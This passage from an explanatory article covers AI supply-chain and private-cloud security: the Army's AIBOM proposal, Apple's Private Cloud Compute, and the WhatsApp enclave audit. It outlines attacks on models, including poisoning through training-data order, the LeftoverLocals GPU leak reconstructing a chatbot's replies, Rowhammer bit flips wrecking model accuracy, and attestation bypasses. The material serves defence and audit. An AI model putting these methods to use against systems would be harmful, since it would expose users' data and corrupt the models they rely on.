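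Part of the design puts security instructions in the text the model reads and relies on the model to follow them, but models differ in how reliably they do so. The paper identifies the same weakness in earlier defences. The limits on an agent's actions are more promising, because ordinary software can enforce them even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

### OpenAI's talks to buy the firm

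In October 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits. The reporters could not learn the price. Harrison notes that the two companies had already worked together on Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's security programme. Trail of Bits had also published security tools for Claude Code, which is made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

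A sale to OpenAI would complicate Trail of Bits' position as an outside assessor. Travers and his AI Village colleagues complained to NIST in 2021 about vendors that judge their own products, and Trail of Bits would be in that position whenever it reviewed an OpenAI model. Other AI companies might also hesitate to show unreleased systems to a competitor's subsidiary. By early December 2026, neither company had announced a deal.

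## Analyses of the AI supply chain and Apple's private cloud

In February 2024 Travers, Michael Brown and Heidy Khlaaf answered a US Army request for advice on securing the AI supply chain. That June, Travers reviewed Apple's plan to process its customers' AI requests in its own data centres.

### What the Army proposed

An AI system's supply chain is the data, code, pre-trained models, tools and hardware that its owner gets from others. Companies already list the components of ordinary programs in a software bill of materials (SBOM). When somebody finds a flaw in one component, a company can search its SBOMs for programs that contain that component.

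The Army wanted something similar for Project Linchpin, its effort to build and deploy AI for intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, the Army's proposed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) had three parts. The first was an SBOM for the software that builds and tests the model. The second described the model, including its architecture, settings, training data and intended use. The third traced where the data came from. The Army also wanted tools to produce these lists automatically.

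Brown and colleagues liked the idea but warned against treating an AI system as ordinary software. Their main objection was that a fixed list of ingredients leaves out some of what happens to a model. Because training steps build on one another, an attacker who controls the order of the data can change the model without altering any records or the list of datasets. An attacker might also change the model's parameters while it is running.

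The proposal left out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI, although these can also have flaws. It also left out models that a company uses through another provider's online service, such as OpenAI's. Even a complete AIBOM could not show that a particular answer came from the model it listed.

The Army could close one of these gaps by adding GPUs, and Brown and colleagues suggested tracking data through each stage of processing to detect changes in its order. The gap with online services is harder to close, because the customer can't list parts that the supplier won't disclose.

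### The three lists for one model

Suppose the Army buys a model that finds vehicles in drone photographs and runs it on its own server. The lists might look like this.

| List | What it records for the vehicle model |
|---|---|
| SBOM | The machine-learning framework, the image-processing libraries and the version of each |
| The Army's AIBOM adds | The model's type, settings and intended use; the training photographs and their sources |
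| Brown and colleagues would add | Who or what labelled the vehicles; each step of cleaning and cropping; digital signatures on the original photographs; the software settings in training and in use; the server's GPU and security settings |

If someone tampered with the cropping step, the SBOM and the Army's AIBOM could both still be accurate, but an investigator could check the longer list's record of that step. If researchers found a flaw in one make of GPU, the Army would need the longer list to find out which of its models ran on those GPUs.

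No version of the AIBOM would detect someone changing the model while it runs, so Brown and colleagues recommended combining it with other protections, such as signing models and checking the settings of the computers that run them. They also wanted tools to collect the AIBOM's information during training, citing Thudi and colleagues' work on the limits of using a finished model to prove unlearning.

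### A database of weaknesses and the price of the tools

A list of components is of little use without a list of known vulnerabilities to check it against. Ordinary software has the CVE database, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Brown and colleagues found that the proposed AI equivalents mostly collected incidents and had no strict definition of an AI vulnerability. They asked for a machine-readable database that defined the term clearly and covered things such as model settings and data-processing steps.

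They considered writing an AIBOM by hand too expensive for all but the simplest systems, partly because other companies hold some of the information. Automated tools would cost about $2 million to $4 million to develop, including the research. The database would cost a similar amount.

They gave no breakdown of these figures. Trail of Bits does research for the Defense Department, so it was also a possible contractor for the work. In its public summary, the firm described practical tools for tracing data as "still years away", which makes any estimate of their cost very uncertain.

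### AIBOM standards since 2024

SPDX, a widely used SBOM format, gained 36 fields for models and datasets in version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 people contributed. The group had started in 2021, so the Army's request did not prompt it.

SPDX 3.0 covers a good part of what Brown and colleagues wanted, including how people collected and processed the data. Its only hardware fields are for sensors and energy use, so, like the Army's proposal, it doesn't cover GPUs. The SPDX group left software configuration and deployment for version 3.1 because they were hard to record.

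The group's experience is also a reason to avoid a very long list. It considered 103 possible fields, and organisations that did not keep such detailed records resisted early drafts meant to cover everything. A full AIBOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. In a trial at a large software company, automatic collection filled only 40% of the fields for models from outside suppliers. Brown and colleagues were right that other companies hold much of the information, but for that reason many of their extra entries would probably have stayed blank.

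By June 2026 there was still no agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. In the Institute for Security and Technology paper *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out that even the G7 countries' list of 48 "minimum elements" is voluntary. Allan Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs.

Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM cannot show how a system is behaving at a given moment. AI agents make this harder because they may pick up new tools and data as they work. The paper leaves hardware for later and describes the history of data processing as still poorly defined.

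It does make progress on online services, because its model contract would require suppliers to keep an inventory that includes the services they use. Many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record missing information as a "known unknown", which would at least let buyers decide whether to accept the risk. This is more realistic than Trail of Bits' 2024 suggestion that commercial AI services adopt open-source principles.

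### Why Apple's servers must decrypt requests

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple protects iMessage with end-to-end encryption, so it cannot read the messages it delivers. But a server running an AI model has to process the contents of a request, so PCC cannot use ordinary end-to-end encryption.

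Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, could solve this problem in principle. A phone could send an encrypted question and get back an encrypted answer without the server being able to read either. In Trail of Bits' *PCC*, Travers admitted that he had at first misread the announcement and thought Apple had achieved this. The method was still too slow for large models serving many people. Apple's 2026 expansion of PCC doesn't use it for its large models either, which suggests that speed is still a problem.

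Travers had only Apple's announcement to work from, because Apple had not yet released any code.

### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

PCC relies on secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas that isolate code and data from the rest of a computer. Apple explains in *Private Cloud Compute* that each server's enclave protects the keys that decrypt requests, so that nobody can copy them.

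Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software the server is running, against a public log. It sends the request only if they match. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while it is running. The server deletes the request after answering.

Apple also designed PCC for what it calls non-targetability, which means that an attacker who breaks into one server should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the information used to route the request, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The phone also encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. To spy on one person, an attacker would have to compromise much of the system and risk discovery.

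Travers thought the conventional security of Apple's private cloud was excellent and went beyond that of most other AI services. He expected signed code to stop attacks such as Sleepy Pickle and his own malicious custom operator, which both depend on running code the owner did not approve.

### Travers' reservations and Apple's answers

His most serious reservation was that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Customers therefore have to rely on Apple to certify servers properly, because their phones would accept a certified server even if it did not meet Apple's own rules.

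Apple answered in 2024 that several of its teams check each server and that an outside observer monitors the process. It also publishes its *SOC 3* (2026), in which management vouches for the controls on preparing PCC servers. These measures would make cheating harder to hide, but Apple still runs the process.

A commenter called mike_hearn, quoted in the blog post *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), explained that this matters more for Apple than for most cloud companies because Apple both makes the chips and runs the servers. When two companies split these jobs, as is usual, the operator can't forge an attestation and the chip maker has no customer data to steal.

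Apple's best answer came in 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that attestation for the most sensitive components there depends on at least two independent suppliers. This largely removes the objection for those components. The arrangement does not apply to servers that use Apple's own chips, and Apple still approves all the software.

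Travers also warned that if Apple trained models in PCC, the models would retain some user data in their parameters. He was right about this effect of training, but he overstated the doubt about Apple's plans. The announcement already said that PCC would use data only to answer the user's request and would not keep it afterwards, which rules out training on it. Apple repeated this requirement in 2026, though it could still change its policy, as Travers feared.

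To protect privacy, Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets only a few approved kinds of log leave a server. Travers thought this might stop Apple's engineers from noticing drift, in which people's requests gradually become less like the training data and the model's answers get worse. Apple later released the source code of its log filter. Researchers can use it to check what leaves a server, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting drift.

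The filter was part of a larger release in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a security guide, source code for several important components, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws. Researchers could also download the compiled software and run it on a Mac in a simulated PCC server.

This largely addressed Travers' concern about Apple's secrecy. But the source code covered only part of the system, and a simulated server is poorly suited to finding flaws in the real chips. Those chips were his other main concern, because Apple's GPUs had been tested less in AI work than Nvidia's.

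### LeftoverLocals

Travers' evidence was LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that Tyler Sorensen discovered while working for Trail of Bits' assurance team. Sorensen and Khlaaf published the research in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). They thanked Travers and four others for feedback in Trail of Bits' public account of the flaw, also called *LeftoverLocals* (2024).

A GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. The affected GPUs did not reliably clear it between programs, so one program could read what another had left behind. An attacker needed fewer than ten lines of GPU code to read the leftover data, but had to run that code on the same machine as the victim.

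Sorensen and Khlaaf used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot running on an AMD graphics card. Each question leaked about 181 megabytes, including enough of the model's parameters to identify which public model the victim was using, so the attacker could download the same one. The attacker then found the input to the model's final layer, only about four kilobytes, and repeated the last calculation to get the chatbot's words. The stolen text had a few missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to understand. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced one part of the chatbot software with their own version.

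They found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia GPUs were not affected, possibly because researchers had found similar leaks in them years before. Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but its M2 chips were still vulnerable when Travers wrote his review.

LeftoverLocals supports Travers's view that Apple's GPUs needed more testing. It is weaker evidence of a danger to PCC, because the attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU and PCC servers run only code that Apple has signed. Travers noted that non-targetability would also make it harder for an attacker to get onto the same server as a chosen victim.

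### Later attacks on Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs remained vulnerable despite more testing. Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto attacked a widely used Nvidia card in *GPUHammer* (2025). They used Rowhammer, which reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. Changing one bit of one parameter could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

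Nvidia recommended error correction, which repairs small memory errors but could slow machine-learning work by up to 10%. The researchers warned that attacks causing more errors might overwhelm it.

Other attacks went further in 2026, including GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026). GPUBreach alters the tables that control access to the GPU's memory, then uses bugs in Nvidia's software to take over the whole computer. In September, *GPUThor* (2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many changed bits as earlier GPU attacks and concluded that error correction was not a secure defence.

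Tom's Hardware reported that the GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks worked only on cards with GDDR6 memory, and that attempts on two newer types failed. None of this research shows a Rowhammer attack on Apple's GPUs. Travers was right to treat GPUs as a weak point in private AI services, but his comparison with Nvidia now looks less reassuring. Researchers have found more flaws in Nvidia's GPUs partly because they have looked harder.

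The comparison also matters less for Apple than it did, because PCC now uses Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple hasn't said which GPU models these are, so it isn't clear whether the known attacks could affect them. An attacker would also need to run code on those servers.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI service

Meta built a service much like PCC to summarise WhatsApp messages without letting its own staff read them. It runs in enclaves on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Meta hired Trail of Bits to test it before launch. Six consultants, not including Travers, did the work in February 2025 with full access to the source code. They found 28 issues, eight of high severity, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

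Several of the flaws let a dishonest server pass its attestation check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system took a fingerprint of its software and then loaded a settings file that the fingerprint did not cover. A dishonest Meta employee could have used the file to load code that copied users' messages, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation.

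Another flaw let an attacker reuse an old attestation. Someone who broke into one server could save its attestation and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere and collect messages from anyone who connected. Meta fixed this by tying each attestation to a random number from the user's connection. The service also didn't check the attestation of its Nvidia GPUs, and Meta fixed that too.

Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in how Meta had built the service, and that enclaves could still work if developers got the details right. This supports Travers' caution about a system he could judge only from a description, because a reviewer would probably find a mistake like the one involving the settings file only by examining the real system.

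According to the firm's article, Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. In the audit itself, however, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) list 16 issues as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as unresolved. The unresolved issues were minor, but two of the partly resolved ones had high severity.

In one of these, phones could not fully confirm that the AMD processor they were trusting was in Meta's custody and had not been tampered with. Meta now publishes the processors' identities in an outside log. It considers this sufficient for now and plans a stronger check. In the other, outsiders could not rebuild the service's software from its source code to confirm that the two matched. Meta has published more of the code and is working on the rest.

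NCC Group (2025), another security firm, audited the service separately and reported 21 findings. It warned that the service's guarantees depended mainly on fairly new AMD and Nvidia security technologies with "imperfect track records". Apple's servers at Google use the same Nvidia technology, but with Intel processors instead of AMD's.
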